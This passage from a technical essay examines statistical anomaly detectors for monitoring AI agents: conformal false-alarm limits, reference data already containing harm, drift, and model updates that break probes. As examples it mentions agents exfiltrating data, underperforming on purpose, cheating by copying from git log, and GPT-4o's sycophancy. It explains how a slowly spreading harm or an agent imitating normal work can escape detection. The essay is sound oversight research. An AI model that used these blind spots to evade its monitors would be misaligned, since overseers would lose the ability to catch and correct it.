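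| Normal or anomalous examples have a smooth density, with a known limit on how fast it changes | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum width |
| The normal region is convex, so every point between two normal points is normal | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The normal region is convex and normal examples have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

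The simplest method assumes a gap between normal and harmful examples, with every harmful example more than a distance τ from every possible normal one. The detector accepts anything within τ of a normal reference example and flags everything else, so it can't miss a harmful example. Its false-alarm rate falls as the reference data cover more of the normal region.

This is a nearest-neighbour detector, except that its threshold, τ, comes from an assumption about harm. A conformal threshold comes from normal data and might be larger than τ, so harmful examples could fall below it and be missed. If it is smaller than τ, the detector has both a limit on false alarms and a guarantee against misses, though the guarantee is only as strong as the evidence for the assumed gap.

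Even with a gap, the method can require an enormous amount of reference data. If normal examples were spread evenly through a 20-dimensional box with sides of length 10τ, covering the box would take more than 10²¹ reference examples. The method is practical only if real normal examples occupy a far smaller region.

A smooth density helps because it can rise only gradually. If the density of harmful examples is zero throughout the normal region, few of them can lie just beyond its boundary. Convexity is harder to justify for language models, because averaging the embeddings of a coding transcript and a customer-service transcript may give a point that doesn't correspond to any normal transcript.

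Other guarantees also depend on the data. In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) analyse how properties of the data distribution affect their detector's performance. According to Garov and Chaudhuri, this work covers mixtures of Gaussians. Fang and colleagues suggest designing different algorithms for different situations rather than expecting any one to work everywhere.

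### Are real harms worst cases?

Impossibility theorems concern the worst domain their assumptions allow, and real harms may be much easier to detect. For example, an agent that steals data has to read the data and send it somewhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data have helpful properties and because tests use "average-case" examples. Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the task is fundamentally difficult, since a dog clearly differs from a car or a truck, even if a classifier trained only on vehicles has no reason to learn the difference.

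Zhang and colleagues offer some support for this reply, despite their own impossibility result. They discuss generative models that gave photographs of house numbers higher likelihoods than the photographs of animals and vehicles they were trained on. They argue that these models had estimated the density badly, because nobody would expect to find a house number in the training collection, however large it was. If the two groups do not overlap, a perfect density model would give every house number a density of zero and separate the groups completely. But Zhang and colleagues also show that very small estimation errors can ruin detection, so a real difference between the groups does not guarantee that a detector will find it in practice.

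The reply is convincing for some harms by AI agents and weak for others. If normal agents never contact unknown servers and the log records every connection, an agent that sends stolen files to one leaves a distinctive trace. Deliberate underperformance may leave no such trace, because an agent that completes 10% of a task on purpose could produce the same transcript as one that finds the task hard. Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector can be perfect when normal and anomalous data overlap, although the unavoidable error may be small if the overlap is small.

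Known harms also make harms seem more distinctive than they are, because people are more likely to discover the ones that look odd. A capable agent that is trying to avoid detection has reason to choose actions that resemble normal work, so its behaviour might be close to a worst case for the detector, even though accidental harms are not.

Evidence for the reply therefore has to concern a particular class of harm. The best evidence would include a reason the harm must leave a trace, such as the need for an outside connection, and a check that the detector's input preserves that trace. Developers would also need harmful examples they had not used to design the detector. These should come from several causes, including agents trying to hide their actions, and should score above the threshold the company actually uses. The normal examples should match the harmful ones in topic and length, or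 the detector might respond to those differences.

Li and colleagues' test with labelled data can help show whether a detector's failure lies in its embeddings or its score. If a flexible classifier trained on many labelled examples cannot find the harm in the embeddings, an unsupervised score on the same embeddings is unlikely to do better. If the classifier succeeds, the embeddings contain the information, but the unsupervised score may still give it too little weight.

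## What if the reference data already contain the harm?

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that every calibration example is normal. But a company that monitors its own agents will usually draw its reference data from deployment logs, and some of those transcripts may already be harmful, a problem statisticians call *contamination*.

The company can search the logs for a known harm and delete the matches, but it can't do this for a harm that nobody has defined, which is the kind an unsupervised detector is supposed to find. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) makes the same point about anomaly detection in general. Large reference sets are also likely to include any harm that isn't extremely rare. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, the chance that 10,000 independent transcripts are all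 harmless is about 1 in 22,000.

Contamination of the training data changes the score so that the harm looks normal, while contamination of the calibration set raises the threshold without changing the score. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, draw the same distinction for conformal methods that predict a range for a numerical value. In their error bound, the terms for chance variation vanish as the samples grow but the terms for contamination remain, so collecting more equally contaminated logs doesn't solve the problem.

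### Harm in the training data

Nearest-neighbour detectors are especially easy to contaminate. If a transcript's anomaly score is its distance to the fifth-nearest reference example, five near copies of a harmful transcript among a million normal ones are enough to give the next copy a low score.

The Mahalanobis distance takes more contamination to mislead, but then even extreme harms can look fairly ordinary. Suppose a share ε of the training examples is harmful and lies δ standard deviations from the normal mean in one direction. These examples pull the mean towards themselves and increase the variance in that direction. The distance of a typical harmful example in that direction becomes

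(1 − ε)δ / √[1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²] < √[(1 − ε)/ε]

With 5% contamination, a harmful example 20 standard deviations from normal scores only 4.2, and the score stays below 4.4 however large δ is. With 1% contamination, the maximum score is just under 10, so the harm adds at most 99 to the squared distance. Across 4,096 independent features, the squared distances of normal examples have a standard deviation of about 90, so even with a clean calibration set and a 5% false-alarm limit, the detector would catch only about 29% of these harmful examples, however extreme they were.

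This effect is known as *masking*. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates it with 200 simulated cases, 20 of them outliers. The outliers pulled an ordinary regression toward themselves, and many normal cases then looked anomalous, which is called *swamping*. A clean calibration set would hold the false alarms caused by swamping within the limit, because the rank argument works for any score, but it would not undo the masking.

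Contamination has similar effects on detectors for other kinds of data. *ContraLog* (2026) describes a detector for computer log files whose performance fell moderately with up to 2% contamination. At 5%, its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, fell to 62%. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) found that contamination noticeably weakened most detectors for tabular data, particularly those that estimate densities. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of time series, attributes the extra misses to new anomalies that resemble the contamination. A harm unlike anything in the training data may therefore still stand out.

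### Harm in the calibration set

Now suppose the training data are clean and the detector scores every harmful transcript above every normal one. The calibration set has 9,999 examples, but 100 of them are harmful. A new harmful transcript of the same kind arrives.

The new transcript is exchangeable with the 100 harmful ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks among them. Its p-value is its rank divided by 10,000, so with a 0.1% false-alarm limit, the detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten. The probability of that is 10/101, or about 10%. If the calibration set were clean, the new transcript would outscore every example in it and the detector would always flag it.

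When 1% of the calibration set is harmful, the detection rate is about 50% at a 0.5% false-alarm limit and 99% at a 1% limit. For a detector this good, the detection rate is roughly the false-alarm limit divided by the harmful share of the calibration set, capped at 100%. Ten times as much calibration data with the same contamination would still give a detection rate of about 10% at a 0.1% limit.

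The company may not notice anything wrong, because the detector raises no false alarms at any of these limits. Every normal transcript has at least 100 calibration examples scoring above it, so its p-value is at least 0.0101.

A detector that catches only one harmful transcript in ten can still discover a common harm. If the same harm makes up 1% of a million new transcripts, the detector flags about 1,000 of the harmful ones, and all the flags are correct. But a common, conspicuous harm in the reference data can keep the detector from finding a rarer, subtler one. If the subtler harm scores above all the normal transcripts but below the 100 harmful ones in the reference data, its p-value is 0.0101, so the detector never flags it at a limit of 1% or less.

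A few contaminated examples can shift the threshold a lot if it depends on the highest scores. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tests whether a language model has memorised a book by comparing it with control text that should not have been in the training data. One popular quotation in a control book can push the threshold close to 1, so the researchers remove such passages when they appear among the highest-scoring ones.

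### When does the false-alarm limit survive?

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, derive a bound on false alarms for a contaminated calibration set. Let n₀ be the number of normal calibration examples, n₁ the number of harmful ones, and b the expected share of those harmful examples that score above the threshold. For a false-alarm limit α, their result is equivalent to

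false-alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] × (b − α)

The false-alarm limit therefore still holds if b is at least α. In the case with 100 harmful calibration examples, a 5% limit gives an actual false-alarm rate of about 4%. A random score has b = α, so contamination doesn't change its false-alarm rate.

The false-alarm rate can exceed its limit if harmful examples tend to score lower than normal ones, but only slightly. If 5% of the reference data are harmful and none of those examples score above the threshold, a 5% limit allows a false-alarm rate of up to 5.3%. The greater danger is usually that contamination makes the detector miss more harmful examples.

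In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, Araz and Spannowsky (2026) simulated the more common case, in which the contaminating examples score high. With 5% contamination, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate fell to about 0.9%. They warn that the limit can fail if an adversary chooses the contaminating examples or if the contamination also enters the detector's training data. A detector trained on the harm may give it low scores, which reduces b.

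Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on six sets of images, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal examples. The table gives averages for a 1% false-alarm limit, with extra detections measured relative to the contaminated calibration set.

| Outliers in the calibration set | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, contaminated set | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Extra detections, all outliers removed | 17% | 55% | 96% |
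| Extra detections, 50 examples labelled | 17% | 52% | 79% |
| False alarms, 50 examples labelled | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| False alarms, highest scores removed without labels | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

At 5% contamination, a clean calibration set would have nearly doubled the number of detections. Every row uses the same detector, trained on data with the same share of outliers, so the table shows only the loss from contamination in the calibration set. The total loss may be larger.

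### Labels and trimming

In the labelling method in the table, a person checks the 50 highest-scoring calibration examples and removes only the confirmed outliers. In the example with 9,999 transcripts, the top 50 would all be harmful, and removing them would raise the detection rate at the 0.1% limit from 10% to 58%. Checking the top 100 would raise it to 100%.

Bashari and colleagues prove that the false-alarm limit still approximately holds after this process if the number of labels is at most α(n + 1), where n is the size of the calibration set. This allows only ten labels in the example. The limit also held in their experiments with more labels than the proof allows, which they say is partly because the outliers were not adversarial.

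Removing the highest-scoring examples without checking them is riskier, because some may be normal. If all 9,999 calibration examples were normal and the company removed the top 100, a detector meant to flag at most 0.1% of normal transcripts would flag about 1.1%, eleven times the limit.

Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, gives conditions under which removal without labels can work. If a filter keeps a share k of normal examples and a share j of harmful ones, contamination changes from ε to

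εj / [(1 − ε)k + εj]

If 5% of the reference data is harmful, a filter that keeps 95% of normal examples and 10% of harmful ones reduces that share to about 0.6%, while a filter that keeps 90% of both leaves it at 5%. Which normal examples the filter keeps should also be unrelated to their anomaly scores, or the filter will distort the threshold. Filtering by the anomaly score itself fails this requirement.

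Training data can be cleaned too. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, track how well an autoencoder reconstructs each example early in training, and remove examples from sparse regions of the resulting space. The method doesn't require an estimate of how much contamination there is, but it does assume that anomalies are sparse, which may not be true of an exploit that an agent uses in thousands of runs.

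Labelling can work even when harms are common in the reference data, but only if the reviewer recognises them. A reviewer who considers copying from `git log` routine will leave those transcripts in the calibration set. Still, reading the highest-scoring reference transcripts is itself a way to search for unknown harms, and a company could do it before monitoring any new traffic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

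A harmful behaviour can also spread through a large part of ordinary traffic. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

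The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

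OpenAI's accounts do not mention an anomaly detector, so we can only reason about whether one could have exposed the change. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the old version's replies were sycophantic and 15% of the new version's were. Suppose also that a detector scores every sycophantic reply higher than any other reply and has a 1% false-alarm limit. A real score would be much less precise, because embeddings tend to represent a text's attitude poorly.

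If the calibration set comes from the new version, the detector flags about 100 of every 10,000 new replies, the same number the company would expect if nothing had changed. The flagged replies would all be sycophantic, but a reviewer might take them for the model's usual style. Min and colleagues' corrupted models posed a similar problem.

If the calibration set comes from the old version, the threshold is lower, and the detector flags about 300 of every 10,000 new replies, three times the old version's rate. No single flag proves anything, since the old version also produced replies like these, but the increase would be easy to notice. An earlier model's traffic is therefore the better reference for a change like this.

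OpenAI probably had its best comparison before launch, when it gave the new version to a small group of users. If it assigned users at random, both versions were answering similar questions in the same period. OpenAI could have compared the two groups of replies, much as Hodoscope compares groups of actions, without waiting for individual replies to look extreme.

A conformal test detects only differences from its reference sample. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) contrasts conformal testing with testing data against a distribution the modeller specifies. Such a test could in principle reveal a fault shared by the reference and new data, but nobody can write down the distribution of good chatbot replies.

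Even a clear alert might not have stopped the launch. It would have shown that the replies had changed, which OpenAI already knew, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Someone would still have had to recognise the change as harmful despite users' favourable reactions.

### The cost of cleaner references

As the first section described, using an earlier model's traffic as the reference also flags harmless changes and misses faults that both models share. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness, so a reference from before those updates would have produced many irrelevant flags, and the conformal limit would not cover them. The company had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a comparison with an earlier version would show only the increase in sycophancy.

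Hand-vetted data can be recent, but they are slow to produce. At ten minutes per transcript, vetting 9,999 would take nearly 1,700 hours. Vetting 50 would take about eight hours, but the smallest possible p-value would then be about 0.02. In their image tests, Bashari and colleagues tried labeling a random 50 examples and calibrating on the normal ones. This caught nothing at a 1% false-positive limit. At a 3% limit, it caught 29% fewer outliers than the full calibration set with 1% contamination, and about as many as the full set with 5% contamination. Fifty labels were far more useful for checking the highest scores in the full set.

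Vetting can also remove too much. Reviewers who reject every odd-looking transcript will discard some that are unusual but harmless. This lowers the threshold and causes false alarms, as trimming without labels does.

A small vetted sample can still help a company check its logs. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) develops tests of whether a dataset is contaminated, using a clean sample for comparison. A positive result would justify a closer look at the logs, although they might differ from the sample in harmless ways. Bashari and colleagues leave open how to use a small clean sample to clean a larger contaminated one without exceeding the false-alarm limit.

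## What happens when deployment traffic changes?

A calibration set describes normal behaviour only at the time the company collected it, even if every transcript in it is harmless. Users later bring new tasks and the company replaces its models, so new normal transcripts no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The rank argument then no longer guarantees a limit on false alarms. Gao's October 2026 audit missed its false-alarm target, which Gao attributed to a mismatch of this kind.

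*Drift* is any change over time in the distribution of deployment data, whether or not anything harmful is happening. For example, users may start giving a company's agents contracts to draft. If the calibration set contains only coding and research, it provides no evidence of how normal contract work scores.

The mix of existing uses may also change. The detector in an earlier example flagged 1% of coding sessions and 21% of research sessions, or 5% overall when coding made up 80% of traffic. If research grows to half of the traffic, the false-alarm rate rises to 11%, although neither kind of session has changed.

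Harms can change form while normal traffic stays the same. An agent that used to copy answers from `git log` might start finding them in a cached file. The false-alarm rate doesn't change, so checks on normal traffic can't show that the detector now misses the cheating.

Finally, the company may update the model itself. The same text then produces different activations, so a detector that reads activations can fail even if users send the same requests.

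### False alarms and detection move separately

Suppose that anomaly scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for normal transcripts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of normal transcripts and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what several changes would do.

| Change | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
| Normal mean rises to 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% |
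| Normal mean rises to 0.5, threshold reset to 2.83 | 1% | 57% |
| Both means rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Harmful mean falls to 2 | 1% | 37% |

If the mean score of normal transcripts rises by 0.5, resetting the threshold brings false alarms back to the limit, but the detector then misses 43% of harmful transcripts instead of 25%. If the scores of harmful transcripts had also risen by 0.5, resetting would have restored both original rates. A company can't tell from normal data alone whether the harmful scores rose too.

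The false-alarm rate is 1% in three of the five rows, while detection ranges from 37% to 75%. A company that tracks only false alarms would see no difference between those three rows.

### When the model is updated

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how model updates affect an unchanged monitor. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from a model's activations, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probes and thresholds to the next version of the model.

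In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update turned the original Mistral 7B, which only continues text, into a model that follows instructions. AUROC fell by less than 0.006. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same even though many more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

Updates from one instruction-following model to the next are closer to what a company would face in deployment. The table shows the four updates of this kind in the main results.

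| Update | False alarms, new ÷ old | Caught before | Caught after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, 3 to 3.1 | 2.25 | 77% | 84% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct, 2 to 2.5 | 1.03 | 74% | 70% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi mini Instruct, 3 to 3.5 | 1.17 | 73% | 74% | 0.978 | 0.977 |

The Mistral update is the most worrying. The share of harmful prompts caught fell by half, but false alarms fell by about 94%, which a company might welcome. The update also changed how the model handles long texts, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

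Shire and Kim also tested a simple fix. They passed 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from the scores. This brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4% of its target in all nine cases in the first part of their study.

The stored prompts can also show whether a repair is needed. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores. This check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught only 2% of the cases where the rate had changed that much.

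For agents, a stored prompt only starts a run, and the rest of an old transcript contains the old model's words and tool calls. Passing that transcript through the new model shows how the activations have changed, but not how the new model would have behaved. A company would need new runs to recalibrate for changes in both activations and behavior.

Updating a model can also make a probe worse at ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for four purposes on two small models. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases after *fine-tuning*, which trains the model further, but in only 1% to 3% after *quantization*, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast, with a drop of 8.1 points in one case after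 fine-tuning on only 256 examples.

Duan also found that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the median loss in detection across all updates was between 3 and 12 percentage points, depending on the probe's purpose. By AUROC, probes for private information were the most fragile and probes for refusals the least. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations but in a different direction.

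This suggests that a detector can be repaired without labels by learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones and keeping the old probe. Duan reports that this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, where a case counted as fixed if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried one version, AUROC held up, but the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases in each part of their study. A company that repairs a detector this way would still have to reset its threshold.

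### Unsupervised detectors and the passage of time

The supervised probes in these studies respond to movement along only one direction, but a Mahalanobis detector responds to movement in every direction, so small shifts can add up. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent features and an update moves the average of each by 0.2 standard deviations. The squared distance rises by an average of 4,096 × 0.04, or about 164, while its standard deviation among normal examples is only about 90. This raises a false-alarm rate of 1% to about 30%. Real features are correlated, so the figure for an actual update could be quite different.

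Few studies directly measure how unsupervised monitors perform across model versions. The closest evidence in earlier sections is the step-by-step detector that flagged 75% of healthy runs from a model it had not been fitted to, but the two models came from different families and were not versions of the same model.

Measurements over time are scarce too, partly because they require dated examples. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that most jailbreak datasets lack timestamps and introduces a dated collection, built partly from archived snapshots of a website that listed current jailbreaks. With dated examples, a researcher can train a detector on one month's traffic and test it on later months. Shuffling the months together would hide any decline in performance, because the detector would have trained on examples of the later attacks.

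Nobody seems to have published a comparable series for harmful agent transcripts, so a company has little basis for assuming that the detection rate it measured at launch still holds six months later.

### Giving old examples new weights

If the mix of normal traffic has changed in a known way, a company can adjust its calibration set instead of replacing it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to weight each old example by how much more common examples like it have become. The weight is the *density ratio*

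w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

where p is the density of normal examples at calibration and q is their density now. The weighted conformal p-value of a new example x is

p_w(x) = [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ)] / [w(x) + W]

where the sum covers only calibration examples that score at least as high as x, and W is the total weight of all n calibration examples. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

The argument for the weighted p-value resembles the rank argument. If we pool the n calibration examples with one new normal example and forget which is new, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one when there is no drift. With drift, an example's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, because examples that have become more common are more likely to have come from the new distribution. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over the new example and every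 calibration example that scores at least as high.

Suppose the calibration set has 800 coding sessions and 200 research sessions, and current traffic is half coding and half research. Each coding session gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each research session 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so W is 1,000. Only 20 calibration sessions, all of them research, score higher than a new research session. A detector with a 5% limit would flag the new session if it used the ordinary p-value of 21/1,001, or 2.1%, but not if it used the weighted p-value of 52.5/1,002.5, or 5.2%.

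Tibshirani and colleagues tested the idea by predicting the noise made by sections of aircraft wing. Their method gave a range that was meant to miss the true value 10% of the time. Under an artificial shift, the ordinary version missed it 17.8% of the time, and the version with the correct weights missed it 9.2% of the time.

Correct weights are hard to get. In *Full conformal novelty detection*, Lee, Popov and Ren (2026) discuss a company that collects harmless prompts from a selected group of people, whose prompts may differ from those of the general public. If the company knows how it selected them, it can calculate the weights. In simulations with a known shift, Lee and colleagues' weighted method caught more outliers than earlier weighted methods. They also tested an unweighted version on real malicious prompts, but they drew the reference and test prompts from the same pool, so the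 test involved no drift.

When the change is unknown, a company has to estimate the weights from current traffic, so the false-alarm limit is only as reliable as that estimate.

Weighting also cannot correct for new normal examples that fall outside the calibration distribution, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* points out. If no calibration transcripts involve contracts, for example, no choice of weights will make them represent normal contract work, so the company has to collect examples of it.

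### How weighting can excuse a spreading harm

The new example's own weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weighted p-value. However extreme its score, the p-value can't be lower than

w(x) / [w(x) + W]

With 1,000 calibration examples of weight 1 and a new example of weight 100, the smallest possible p-value is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. A detector with a p-value cutoff of 0.05 can't flag the new example, even if it scores higher than every calibration example.

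The same floor would apply to harmful behavior that becomes more common. A common way to estimate the weights, described in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026), is to train a classifier to tell calibration examples from current ones, then turn its probabilities into density ratios. The classifier detects whatever has become more common, whether or not it is harmless. Strictly, q should be the density of new *normal* examples, but live traffic also contains harmful ones.

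Suppose a harmful behaviour made up 0.01% of traffic when the company collected its 1,000 calibration examples, and none of them contained it. The table shows what happens if the behaviour spreads and the classifier estimates its weight correctly.

| Share of current traffic | Weight | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.092 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.526 |

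With a 1% limit, the detector can still flag the harmful behaviour when it makes up 0.1% of traffic. If the behaviour spreads to 1% of traffic, the method treats it as drift and doesn't flag it.

A larger calibration set lowers the floor but doesn't solve the problem. About ten of 100,000 calibration examples would contain the harmful behaviour, and each would also get a weight of 100. Weighting makes the old calibration set match current traffic, including its harmful behaviour, so the result is the same as if the set were contaminated.

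*Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) describes a safer version that allows only chosen features to drift. For example, a company could let the weights depend on the type of task and the user's language, but not on what the agent did. If an agent started uploading files during coding sessions, those sessions would get the same weight as any other coding session, so their p-values could still be very low. This version fails if the harm occurs mainly in a type of task whose share of traffic is growing, because the weight rises with that share. It also flags harmless changes in how agents do a given task.

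### What weighting costs

Unequal weights make a calibration set less informative. A common measure is the *effective sample size*,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the coding and research example, 1,000 calibration examples count as 640. If research grew to 90% of traffic, they would count as about 246, because nearly all the weight would fall on the 200 research sessions.

Hennhöfer and Preisach measured how weighting affects detection on nine standard anomaly-detection datasets, with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. On a set of breast-tumour measurements with 178 reference examples, the ordinary method detected 28% of anomalies and the weighted method detected none. Neither method detected any on the other four datasets with fewer than 800 reference examples. On a chemical dataset with 1,482 reference examples, both detected every anomaly.

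The reference and test examples came from random splits of the same data, so there was no real drift for the weights to correct. The drop in performance on the tumour data therefore came entirely from estimating the weights. A company that turns on weighting as a precaution could see a similar drop without any benefit.

Randomising the p-values removes the floor but adds noise. On the tumour data, the randomised weighted method caught 9% of anomalies. Hennhöfer and Preisach propose fitting a smooth curve to the weighted scores and reading p-values from its tail. This caught 35%, but it loses the exact conformal guarantee, and its p-values for extreme scores depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

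Weights also complicate testing many transcripts at once. Jin and Candès show that weighted p-values can lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure relies on, so the false discovery rate may exceed its intended limit even when the weights are correct. They give a modified procedure that keeps the rate within the limit.

### How much of the guarantee can drift destroy?

Without weights, the total variation distance limits how far false alarms can rise, just as it limited detection earlier. If new normal examples are independent of the calibration set, then

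false-alarm rate ≤ α + TV(P_old, P_new)

where α is the original limit. Suppose 5% of new normal traffic is of an entirely new kind and the rest is unchanged. The distance is then at most 5%, so a 1% limit becomes at most 6%.

The bound can be much higher than the actual false alarm rate. When the normal mean rose from 0 to 0.5 in the first example, the distance between the old and new score distributions was about 0.20, so the bound allowed almost 21% false alarms, but the actual rate was 3.4%. In other cases the bound is close to the actual rate, and even a small amount of new traffic can push that rate far above a strict limit. For example, if the limit is 0.1% and the detector flags all of the 1% of normal traffic that is new, the false alarm rate rises to about 1.1%, which is the most the bound allows.

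Similar results cover data points that depend on earlier ones. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof by Oliveira and colleagues that conformal methods with a separate calibration set remain valid for many such processes, though with a weaker guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives a false-alarm guarantee for weighted thresholds without assuming exchangeability.

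The same reasoning applies to harmful examples. If a harm changes form, its detection rate can fall by at most the distance between the old form and the new one. For a harm nobody has seen, neither the distance nor the original detection rate is known, so we can't use the bound to estimate how often it will be detected.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A company can also stop modelling the drift and simply adjust the threshold after every transcript. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the rule

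q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α)

where q_t is the threshold for transcript t, e_t is 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 1% and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each transcript without one lowers it by 0.0005.

Adding up the adjustments over T transcripts gives

number of alarms − αT = (q_{T+1} − q₁)/η

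If the threshold stays within a range of width D, the alarm rate therefore differs from α by at most D/(ηT). For D = 5 and T = 100,000 transcripts, this bound is 0.1 percentage points. It holds for any sequence of scores, including one chosen by an adversary.

The guarantee on the long-run alarm rate holds so widely because it follows only from arithmetic on the threshold. It covers true and false alarms together, so the long-run rate is the same whether or not agents are misbehaving.

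Suppose harmful transcripts grow from almost none to 10% of traffic, with the same scores as in the first example. A fixed threshold would still catch 75% of them, and the overall alarm rate would rise from 1% to 8.4%. The adaptive threshold would adjust until only 1% of all transcripts trigger an alarm, so it could then catch at most a tenth of the harmful ones.

The speed of a change determines whether anyone notices it. If every score rises by 3, Atarmla proves that the adaptive detector raises about 3/η extra alarms in total, or 60 in this example, before its alarm rate returns to 1%. A sudden rise produces these alarms in a burst. If scores rise by 0.0001 per transcript, the same 60 alarms are spread over 30,000 transcripts, which would normally produce 300 alarms. The alarm rate then stays at 1.2% throughout, however far the scores have risen.

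Even that small excess can be detectable, because adaptive alarm rates vary less than they would if alarms were independent. In one of Atarmla's simulations, the rate over 3,200 observations varied about a fifth as much. A company that assumed independence would look for a larger excess than necessary.

The change also shows up in the threshold, which would rise from about 2.3 to 4.3 in the example where harm grows to 10% of traffic. A company that logs its threshold, or runs a copy of the original detector alongside the adaptive one, could see the change even though the alarm rate looks normal.

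Atarmla also proves a limitation of every monitor. Suppose a monitor must keep its false-alarm rate within a set limit whenever normal scores drift by no more than v per step. If a harm makes scores drift at that speed or slower, the monitor can't reliably detect it, because the scores look the same as permitted drift. Even a harm that moves scores twice as fast can be hidden if normal scores are drifting the other way. More data or a cleverer test on the same scores would not help, so the company would need other information that separates harm from ordinary change.

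### Testing whether traffic has changed

A *conformal test martingale* doesn't adapt to drift but tests for it. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each new p-value multiplies it by a factor that is large for small p-values. One common choice gives, after n transcripts,

M_n = ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1

If the p-values are uniform and independent, as they should be when nothing has changed, each factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. The probability that the money ever reaches λ is then at most 1/λ, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long monitoring continues.

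With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise the money from 1 to 125 and set off the alarm.

Weak evidence can also build up over many transcripts. Suppose 1% of transcripts become harmful and each has a p-value of 0.001. With ε = 0.5, the money tends to shrink, because the losses on normal transcripts outweigh the gains on harmful ones. With ε = 0.94, the bets are smaller and the money tends to grow, reaching 100 after about 2,800 transcripts. Nobody knows in advance how common a harm will be, so researchers often spread the money over many values of ε.

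Betting losses during quiet periods can also delay an alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes a version of the test that keeps starting new bets, which makes it more sensitive to late changes. In its demonstration, the share of anomalies rises from 0% to 100% over 1,000 observations, a much larger change than most harms would cause.

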